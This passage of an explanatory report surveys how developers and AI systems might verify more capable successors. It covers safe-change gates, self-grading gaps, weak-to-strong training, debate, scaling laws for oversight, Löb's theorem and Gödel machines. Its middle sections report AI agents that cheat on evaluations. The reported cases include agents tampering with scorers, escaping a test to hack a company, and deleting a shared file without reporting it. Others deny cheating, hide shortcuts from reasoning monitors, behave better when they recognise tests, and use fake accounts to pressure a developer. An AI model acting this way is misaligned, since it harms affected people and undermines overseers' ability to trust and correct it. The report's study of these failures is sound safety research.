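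The figure of 500,000 assumes that the gate accepts half of all proposals, which requires tiny changes, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 per weight for this network. At a standard deviation of 0.01, which Scrivens used when testing classifiers on the same network, the proof-based gate would accept fewer than one change in a million. A classifier might do little better. Safe and unsafe changes to three other simulated robots differed by only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, which by the same calculation as before gives a ceiling of fewer than two in a million.

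Tiny safe changes also may not add up to much improvement. When Scrivens searched for better weights inside the safe region, the robot's performance rose by about 3%. Ten rounds of moving to the best weights found, testing them fully and drawing a new safe region around them raised it by about 10%.

The gap comes from an assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap, though Scrivens presents it as a gap between classification and verification. The ceiling applies if, for every safe change, there is an unsafe one that the gate cannot distinguish from it. But around a system with a known safety margin, there is a region with no unsafe changes. A classifier that could recognise this region would also avoid the ceiling.

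For language models of a useful size, Scrivens had no practical way to compute a proven limit on how much a change in weights can alter behaviour. The experiments instead used an estimate from samples, multiplied by five for safety. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, all 50 random changes inside the estimated region were safe, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity stayed below twice its starting value, and perplexity does not measure whether a model gives harmful advice. In another experiment, which used an estimated limit for a simulated robot arm, one of five runs let through six unsafe changes in 400 checks.

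A safe region is also only as reliable as the test of the system at its centre. Scrivens trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights, and tested it with ten hostile prompts whenever it left the current region. The model passed all 42 tests. In a second run with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 tests.

### What the results leave open

Moser and colleagues' theorems rule out a gate that is right about every possible program, but they leave room for self-improvement and for a gate that is useful on the programs a developer is likely to see. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also applies Rice's theorem to self-improvement, and concludes that the theorem limits self-improvement without making it impossible. Missing an improvement may also do no harm. When the gate rejects Q, Q does exactly what a program that just outputs 1 would do, and a sound gate can accept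 that program. An incomplete gate holds back progress only if it also rejects every other way of writing the improvement.

A developer can also restrict what the system may change. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, had an agent repair small programs with eight yes-or-no inputs, so the gate could test all 256 input combinations and never be wrong. An agent allowed to change all seven operations in a program could produce 2,187 different functions, while one allowed to change only four could produce 81. Telling the agent which input had failed cut the average number of tests from 1,094 to about 10 without changing which functions the gate would accept. A system can therefore get much better at finding improvements while the range of improvements open to it stays the same.

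Most real gates compare scores on a sample of tasks, so chance also affects the result. Lu argues that a developer who picks successors this way needs fresh test data, a limit on the total risk of error, and an allowance for differences between the test and actual use. For instance, to keep the chance of any false acceptance below 5% over 100 comparisons, the developer could allow a 0.05% chance in each. Asking an AI judge the same question many times does not guarantee such a limit, because the judge may repeat the same mistake.

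Moser and colleagues' theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program that always answers on its own. This does not show that people judge well. If a program could predict a reviewer's verdicts perfectly, a candidate could include that program and defeat the reviewer just as Q defeats the gate. But a reviewer can approve a successor for limited use and withdraw the approval later. People can also change the standard when they notice that it leaves out something they care about, such as the slow answers in the four-task example.

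## How well people and models judge systems stronger than themselves

A reviewer who can't test every case or demand a proof has to judge a successor from samples of its work. If the successor is more capable than the reviewer, the reviewer may be unable to recognise some of its mistakes. Researchers study this problem with questions whose answers they know but hide from the judge, who may be a person or a weaker language model.

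### Models that grade their own answers

In the simplest case, a model grades its own work, so the judge and the designer are equally capable. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to some mathematics problems are right. The model writes many answers to each problem, grades them and keeps those with the highest grades. If 66% of the answers it keeps are right, its generation-verification gap is 6 percentage points. A model that grades at random has a gap of zero. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this gap because a model with a positive gap can improve by training on the answers it keeps.

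The table gives results for one model family, Qwen-1.5, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models judged each answer either immediately or after reasoning in writing. The figures are relative gaps, which account for how much room each model had to improve.

| Weights | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62% | −0.07% |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36% | 1.04% |
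| 4 billion | 4.55% | 2.26% |
| 7 billion | 7.46% | 3.98% |
| 14 billion | −6.09% | 1.79% |
| 32 billion | −2.30% | 3.07% |
| 72 billion | 4.61% | 3.43% |

The smallest model could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the gap then grew with size up to 7 billion weights. But when the next two models gave immediate verdicts, the answers they kept were worse than a random selection would have been. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap generally grew with the computation used in pre-training. Even so, a larger model can be a worse judge of its own answers, depending on how it is asked.

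The gap also depends on the task. Song and colleagues found none on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, perhaps because a model that doesn't know who wrote a book can't tell whether its guess is right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models verify facts better than they produce them only at some levels of exposure to those facts in training, and that they sometimes produce facts better than they verify them. Even an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out correctly. Checking a finished sudoku grid is much easier than solving the puzzle, but only the largest models that Song and colleagues tested gained anything from checking their own solutions.

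When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, grading and training, the gap between the model's ability to grade answers and its ability to write them closed within two or three rounds. A model trained on the answers it grades highest soon writes mostly answers that it grades highly, so its grades no longer separate good from bad. Epoch AI found that models ranked their own output above better work by people, which suggests a similar weakness in open-ended research.

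### Grading a stronger model's answers

A separate judge may have different blind spots from the model it judges, but judging is harder when that model is stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o to filter the answers of models of varying strength. Filtering helped most when the model that wrote the answers was weak to medium, partly because weak models make mistakes that are easier to spot. Some weaker models overtook stronger ones after filtering, while in other pairs filtering widened the stronger model's lead.

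Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right answers from both a weak model and a strong one. The weak model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers. About 82% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of 22 points. The strong model is right 90% of the time, but its mistakes are so plausible that the judge accepts 80% of them. About 91% of its accepted answers are right, a gain of one point. The judge adds almost nothing for the strong model, even though a larger share of the accepted answers is right than with the weak model.

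### Training a stronger model on weaker labels

A supervisor might not have to catch every mistake if a stronger model can work out from imperfect examples what the supervisor wants. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

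share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover nothing.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a weaker model, then measured how much of the gap it closed between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered about a quarter of the gap on a set of 22 language tasks. The share rose to nearly 80% when they changed the training to reward GPT-4 for confident answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor. Results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest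 to judging advice. Ordinary training on that task usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had already been trained on a lot of human writing about tasks like those in the experiment, so the labels only had to bring out abilities it already had. No comparable writing exists for tasks beyond human ability. Future models may also become very good at predicting human mistakes, so they could learn to reproduce their supervisors' mistakes instead of correcting them.

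In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues explained some of the gain by proving that, under two conditions, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the amount by which the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's average squared error is 10 and the student's predictions differ from the labels by 4 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 6. The true answer must be among the rules the student can learn, and the student must also be able to learn any blend of two such rules. The student gains because it cannot fit some of the supervisor's mistakes, which suggests that the gain should shrink if it can fit them all. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they get more capable, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. A supervisor and a student that share mistakes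 can correct fewer of each other's.

AI agents later outperformed human experts at using weak models to train stronger ones, but the agents could aim for a score because the experimenters had the correct labels. A developer whose successor works on questions that nobody can answer would have no correct labels for measuring the ceiling, and so could not tell whether the successor had recovered 80% of the performance gap or 10%.

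### Debate with real judges

Debate between two strong systems gives a weak judge more help, but its theoretical guarantees assume perfect play, so the method needs to be tested in experiments. Most experiments make the judge weaker than the debaters by hiding information from it. The debaters can read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers and the debate.

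In an early experiment in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that two-turn debates between people did not help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates between people, and judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. A program marked each quotation that appeared in the story, so the judge knew those were real. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. This matters for successors because more persuasive debaters could easily have made judges less accurate.

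Debate's advantage seems to come mostly from the debaters having read a text that the judge has not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weak models judge strong ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had read something the judge had not. When the debaters' only advantage was better reasoning, results were mixed. A person judging a successor's design would have both less information and weaker reasoning than the debaters, and quotations would do little to show whether an argument about the design was sound.

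### Estimates for larger gaps in ability

Experiments like these cover only the gaps between existing models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens as the gap widens. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and rated players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A model's skill at a particular oversight game may not always rise with its general ability. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill rises in a straight line with general ability between two plateaus, one where the model is too weak to play properly and one where extra ability no longer helps.

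Engels and colleagues also considered a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time. They calculated the best number of steps for each of four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

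| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about identifying hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger still. These estimates come from small games with particular rules, and a better protocol might do much better. But even at the highest of these rates, oversight fails almost half the time, and a developer relying on such a chain would need oversight to work in every generation.

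### What happens when models can gain from fooling the check

In the grading experiments, the model that wrote the answers usually had nothing to gain from a wrong verdict. A model can gain from one when training rewards it for passing a test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

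In December, the security startup Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. For each model, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios use 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, assigned to free space in shared file storage, deleted a 9.1-gigabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

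GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google made both Gemini models, so the large difference between them probably reflects how it trained each one. CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded from its own tests that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability and seemed to stem from its training. A more capable successor therefore won't necessarily cheat more, but its capability alone won't stop it from cheating.

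AISI's tests also show how hard cheating is to detect. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In cybersecurity tests with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI asked the models directly whether they had cheated, but most did not admit it. Reading their written reasoning also missed some cases. AISI has people read through the runs before it publishes a result, which is slow and works only while people can follow what the model did.

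Reading a model's reasoning is still one of the most useful checks, because many models work through a problem in ordinary language before they act. The joint paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended more research into this check but warned that it may be fragile. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally damaged it, because a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

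If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. It mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. There was only one run with the penalty, and it was small and did not feed into any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have had similar lapses, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a section of Anthropic's August report about reasoning that came under pressure from grading.

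### Judging new models in practice

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes a case for trusting its own models. It assesses the risk that they will cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended, and rates that risk as low, up from very low in February's report. Anthropic argues that the models probably can't do much harm without someone noticing, that severe hidden problems are very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from any that existed. It supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, and tests of the new models. It also had Claude review the assessment.

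In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

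A judgement that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for every successor, and it gets weaker each time. Finding no higher risk is weak evidence of safety if the methods could not have detected one. Suppose a test detects a dangerous model only 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A reviewer who initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10% should still put it at about 8% after the model passes.

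Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR (2026) had received additional material for its March review of an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

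GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Suppose a model recognised 90% of tests and never cheated in those, but cheated in 8% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.8%, and its rate in real use could be ten times as high. Gray Swan's figures don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves like this. Its low rate may be the result of better training, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

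AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Finding out would require a test that the models cannot tell from real use, and such a test is likely to become harder to build as models become more capable.

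## Why a reasoner cannot prove its equal trustworthy

A proof about how a successor makes decisions would hold whether or not the successor knew that someone was testing it. The parent can't predict every decision of a smarter successor, because if it could, it could make those decisions itself and would already be as smart. To get such a proof, it therefore needs a reason to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Yudkowsky and others call this problem Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

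The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would play. As the Alignment Forum article *Vingean reflection* points out, they could still conclude from how it searched through possible continuations that it would be trying to win. People trust themselves in a similar way. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), someone about to visit a new city plans a driving route but not every step. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, presents the problem of establishing such trust as one part of ensuring that an intelligence explosion would serve human interests.

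### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The problem is easiest to state exactly for a parent that reasons by formal proof. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Because numbers can encode proofs, some statements of arithmetic are in effect about what T can prove. Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem (1931) that if T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

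The reflection principle for T is the statement that whatever T proves is true. One case of it is "if T proves that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove a case of this form, "if T proves P, then P", only when T already proves P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P", where "provable" means provable in T. Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P".

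1. If T had a proof of L, it could check that proof mechanically, and so could also prove "L is provable". Combining this with L itself would give a proof of P.
2. That argument is simple enough to carry out inside T. So T proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if P is provable, then P". Joining the two gives "if L is provable, then P".
4. The last statement is L. So T has proved L.
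5. T can check this proof of L, so it proves "L is provable". Together with L, this gives P.

Gödel's theorem follows if we take P to be "0 = 1". The statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that T is consistent. If T could prove this statement, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, and would therefore be inconsistent.

A mathematician who has proved P in T can still use P, but T cannot prove in advance that proofs nobody has found yet are sound. A proof in T of its own consistency would also be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

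### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. In a simplified version of their case, a parent takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but runs on a faster computer. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof that it is safe. The natural argument has four lines:

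1. The successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So if the successor takes an action b, then "b is safe" is provable in T.
3. If "b is safe" is provable in T, then b is safe.
4. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent can prove line 1 by examining the successor's code, and line 2 follows from it. Line 3 is the reflection principle applied to safety claims. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove line 3 for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. To reach line 4 this way, it would have to prove that every action available to the successor is safe, including terrible ones that the successor would never choose.

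Suppose b is the action of deleting a hospital's records, and the parent can prove b is unsafe. Line 3 then amounts to the claim that T contains no proof that b is safe. But if T were inconsistent, it would contain a proof of everything, including that b is safe. To prove that no such proof exists, the parent would have to prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So the argument can't establish even that a faster copy of the parent won't delete the records. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

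The Löbian obstacle affects even the most ordinary successor, one with the same rule and axioms. The limits that Moser and colleagues proved for automatic gates, by contrast, come from unusual programs, which a developer can often reject.

The argument depends on the successor being free to use proofs of any length. If the successor considered only proofs of up to a million symbols, the parent could in principle confirm line 3 by checking every one. But it would then be doing the successor's work in advance, which Vingean reflection is meant to avoid.

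Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same obstacle in an agent that compares actions by expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of their possible outcomes. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A component that it does not fully trust suggests alternatives, each with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. People who believe T's theorems can see that, by the agent's own model of the world, it never does worse than its fallback. The agent can't approve a successor of the same design this way, because the reasoning depends on T's theorems being true.

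A reasoner's designers can't solve the problem by adding the reflection principle as an axiom. If the new system could apply the principle to its own proofs, then by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that lacks the principle can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button.

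### How strength runs out over generations

A parent can prove that a weaker system is trustworthy. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Let T₁ be T₀ with the reflection principle for T₀ added, T₂ be T₁ with the principle for T₁ added, and so on. A parent that uses T₇ can prove line 3 for a successor that uses T₆, so it can approve that successor. The successor can then approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

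Each step down also loses theorems, including some that are not about consistency. One example concerns a sequence that can start from any whole number. Starting from 4, which is 2², we change every 2 to a 3, which gives 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. We then write 26 using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, which gives 41, and so on. The numbers grow for an extremely long time but eventually fall to 0, and the sequence reaches 0 from every other starting number too. The usual axioms for whole numbers, called Peano arithmetic, are enough to prove this for any particular starting number, but not for all of them at once. Adding the reflection principle for Peano arithmetic makes the general statement provable. A parent with that principle could therefore prove a theorem that its successor, using Peano arithmetic alone, could not.

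By contrast, each of Myhill's machines can produce offspring that prove more than it can, but it can't prove that their extra axiom is true. A line of machines can therefore gain strength if parents don't have to prove their offspring trustworthy, but it loses strength if they must do so by this method.

Starting higher makes the countdown longer. The axioms of a system numbered 10³⁰ take barely more space to write down than those of T₇, but an agent that started there and dropped a billion levels every second would need about 30 trillion years to reach T₀. Someone would have to trust the starting system, but Fallenstein and Soares note that the systems are all consistent under the assumption mathematicians usually make to show that ZFC is consistent. The countdown still ends if the agent starts at an infinite level, because every descending sequence of such levels is finite.

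Running out of levels may therefore never matter in practice. Fallenstein and Soares still find the method unsatisfactory. A more basic fault is that no agent in this sequence is a tiling agent, meaning one whose rule allows it to build successors that use the same rule. A parent that uses T₇ can't approve a successor that also uses T₇, or one that has adopted a useful new axiom, however good its reasons. Other repairs avoid the loss of strength, for example by limiting which of the successor's theorems the parent has to trust.

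### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites its own software only after proving that the change is useful. It runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the world and can start as any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, initial software, what is known about its environment, and which events count as rewards or penalties. They also include standard mathematics and probability theory. Its utility function is usually the expected total reward over the rest of its life.

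The search tries short programs that write proofs, and divides time among them as Levin's search does. Each program can also write a piece of code, called switchprog, that would change the machine's software. A program can add a line to a proof only by using an axiom, a rule of inference or a fact read from the machine's own memory, so every proof is valid. The machine runs switchprog when it has proved that doing so at a given time has a higher expected utility than carrying on with its current software. The new code can replace everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. That includes the search for proofs, and even the utility function if the change has higher expected utility under the old one.

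In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year lifetime and a hard problem to solve might prove that it should spend the first ten years building faster hardware. A person would have to decide this with much less certainty.

Schmidhuber calls each such rewrite globally optimal. Continuing with the current software includes adopting any better rewrite it might find later, so a proof that switching now beats continuing also shows that it beats waiting for something better. But the rewrite may not be the best one possible, because a much better one may have no proof, or a proof that the search would take a trillion years to find.

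The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it also requires them to be true. Suppose one axiom gives a bridge's load limit as ten tonnes when the real limit is five. The axioms may still be consistent, and the machine may prove that it should drive an eight-tonne truck across.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle affects both sides of a Gödel machine's comparison between switching to a candidate and keeping its current software. If the candidate is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the current machine can't prove in general that the candidate's later rewrites will be good. It also can't prove an upper limit on how well it would do by keeping its current software. If its axioms were inconsistent, that software could prove any rewrite useful and might happen to adopt an ideal one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching is better.

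Some rewrites seem to escape the problem. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever forever. The machine's initial software begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, while a program that only presses the lever would earn the highest possible reward from then on. Continuing the set-up phase would waste at least a moment, even if the machine found an ideal rewrite immediately afterwards. The proof that switching is better therefore does not depend on whether any later proof is correct.

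Schmidhuber also expects it to be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worthwhile, but on Fallenstein and Soares's analysis the proof is not easy. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine can't prove that all those it will find are good. The obstacle is therefore most serious for changes from one self-improving machine to a better one, which recursive self-improvement needs. In the discussion *AI reflection problem*, one participant suggests keeping the proof searcher fixed and letting it rewrite only the program that acts. This avoids the need to trust a new proof searcher, but the search never gets any faster.

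Nobody has built a Gödel machine at a useful scale. Blind search for proofs takes far too long, and the machine can't improve its search until the original search has found the first proof. Proof search is less of a barrier than it was in 2003, because AI models now write long formal proofs in Lean. The machine would also need true axioms about its environment and an exact utility function, which nobody can write for a system that does research or gives advice. No known method can prove that a useful change to a large language model's weights will raise its expected utility.

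According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have replaced proof with tests, and none in use has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. But Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring a proof for each change a program makes to itself. A narrow proof, such as one showing that an edit to a scaffold never gives the agent access to new files, would not require a theory of everything the agent will later do.

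### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but most reasoning by humans and language models does not take place in a formal system. People trust doctors, bridges and their own future decisions without proving them reliable, and a mathematician can believe a colleague's theorems without first proving that mathematics is consistent. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although such agents can still run into the procrastination paradox.

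Engineers also prove useful things about programs without any general trust in proofs. They might show that a controller never lets a robot exceed a certain speed by dividing the controller's possible states into a few hundred groups and checking each one. A parent could do the same for its successor, and could choose a successor that is easy to check. This works for one generation at a time. But the parent may also want to know that the millionth generation will be safe, even though a far more capable system will have designed it using principles the parent doesn't understand. The parent can't check that design in detail, so it needs a general argument that safe systems build only safe systems. For systems that act on proofs, this argument runs into the Löbian obstacle.

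The main reason to want proof is that small error rates add up. To keep the chance of a seriously harmful error below 1% over a billion independent changes, the chance of such an error in each change would have to be below about one in 100 billion. Establishing that by testing would take about 300 billion tests without a failure for every change.

A proof can also be wrong if an axiom is false or the definition of safety leaves something out. But if every generation relies on the same axioms and definition, this risk does not grow with each change the way the risk from independent errors does. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use something like it when they need very high confidence in a property of a successor's code.

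How much this matters depends on how many changes a system makes without an outside check, and on whether its errors can be undone. AIDE² accepted only seven rewrites in its main run, and people could examine each one or return to an earlier version. If each of seven changes had a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 7%. The error rate may also fall as successors get better at checking their own designs. If it started at 1% and halved with every generation, the total chance of error would stay below 2% however long the process went on. That would require each generation's judgement to improve at least as fast as its designs become harder to judge, which no formal result guarantees.

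## Proposed solutions to the self-trust problem

Löb's theorem prevents a parent from proving in general that an equal successor's proofs are sound. Logicians and AI researchers have found several ways around this. Each has a drawback, usually that it rules out some kind of goal for the agent or has no prospect of running on a real computer.

### Sequences of ever stronger systems

In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when a mathematician starts with a system of arithmetic and repeatedly adds an axiom that the current system is consistent. Myhill's machines follow the finite steps of such a sequence, but Turing continued past them. Combining the axioms from all the finite steps gives a system at the first infinite level, and adding the axiom that this system is consistent gives the system at the next level.

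Turing proved that for every program that never stops, some sequence of this kind contains a proof of that fact one level past the first infinite level. In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that sequences that add a form of the reflection principle at each step can prove every true statement of arithmetic. This does not contradict Gödel's incompleteness theorems, because the difficulty now lies in choosing the sequence.

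For any program P, we can write a second program that lists the axioms of a system S. At stage n, the second program runs P for n steps, then adds the n-th consistency axiom if P has not stopped, or the axiom that S itself is consistent if P has stopped. If P never stops, S is the ordinary system at the first infinite level. If P does stop, S has an axiom stating its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. The next system in the sequence has the axiom that S is consistent, so it can prove that P never stops.

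But this axiom is true only if P never stops, which is what we wanted to find out. No program can list every good description of such sequences without also listing bad ones, because we could use that list to find out which programs run forever.

As with Myhill's machines, each system also proves only that earlier ones are consistent, whereas a parent needs to trust its successor.

### Constructions that approve equals

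A parent needs a sequence in which each system trusts the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 work on the Löbian obstacle included infinite sequences of this kind. Benja Fallenstein found a version in which each system proves the next one consistent. System n consists of Peano arithmetic plus one axiom: "unless one of the first n proofs in ZFC leads to a contradiction, system n + 1 is consistent". The system can check the first n proofs, so it can prove that its successor is consistent.

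The sequence is safe if ZFC is consistent, even though it looks circular. If ZFC were inconsistent, the exception would apply from some number m onwards, and system m would add nothing to ordinary arithmetic. System m − 1's claim that system m is consistent would then be true, so system m − 1 would also be consistent, and so on back to system 0. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, system 0 is consistent. Now suppose system 0 were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this and would therefore prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

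For some goals, a parent can rely on its successor's proofs if it knows that the successor's proof system is consistent. If "the robot never enters room 5" is false, a finite calculation in the agent's model of the world shows when the robot enters. A system that includes basic arithmetic can carry out that calculation, so it would contradict itself if it also proved the false claim. No finite calculation of this kind can refute "someone will eventually press the button", so a parent can rely on a proof of that claim only if it trusts the successor's theorems to be true.

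Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that this stronger trust can't continue forever. If every system in an infinite sequence proves that the next one's theorems are true, then every system in it has some false theorems about whole numbers. Agents that use such a sequence can fall into the procrastination paradox, where each agent leaves a button for a later one to press and no one ever presses it. Nothing they observe contradicts their belief that someone will press it, because someone still might. A deadline removes the paradox, since "someone will press the button by noon" can turn out false at noon.

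In Fallenstein's sequence, each successor is still slightly weaker than its parent. Another Fallenstein construction, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same system. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and a weakened reflection principle: if κ is above 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

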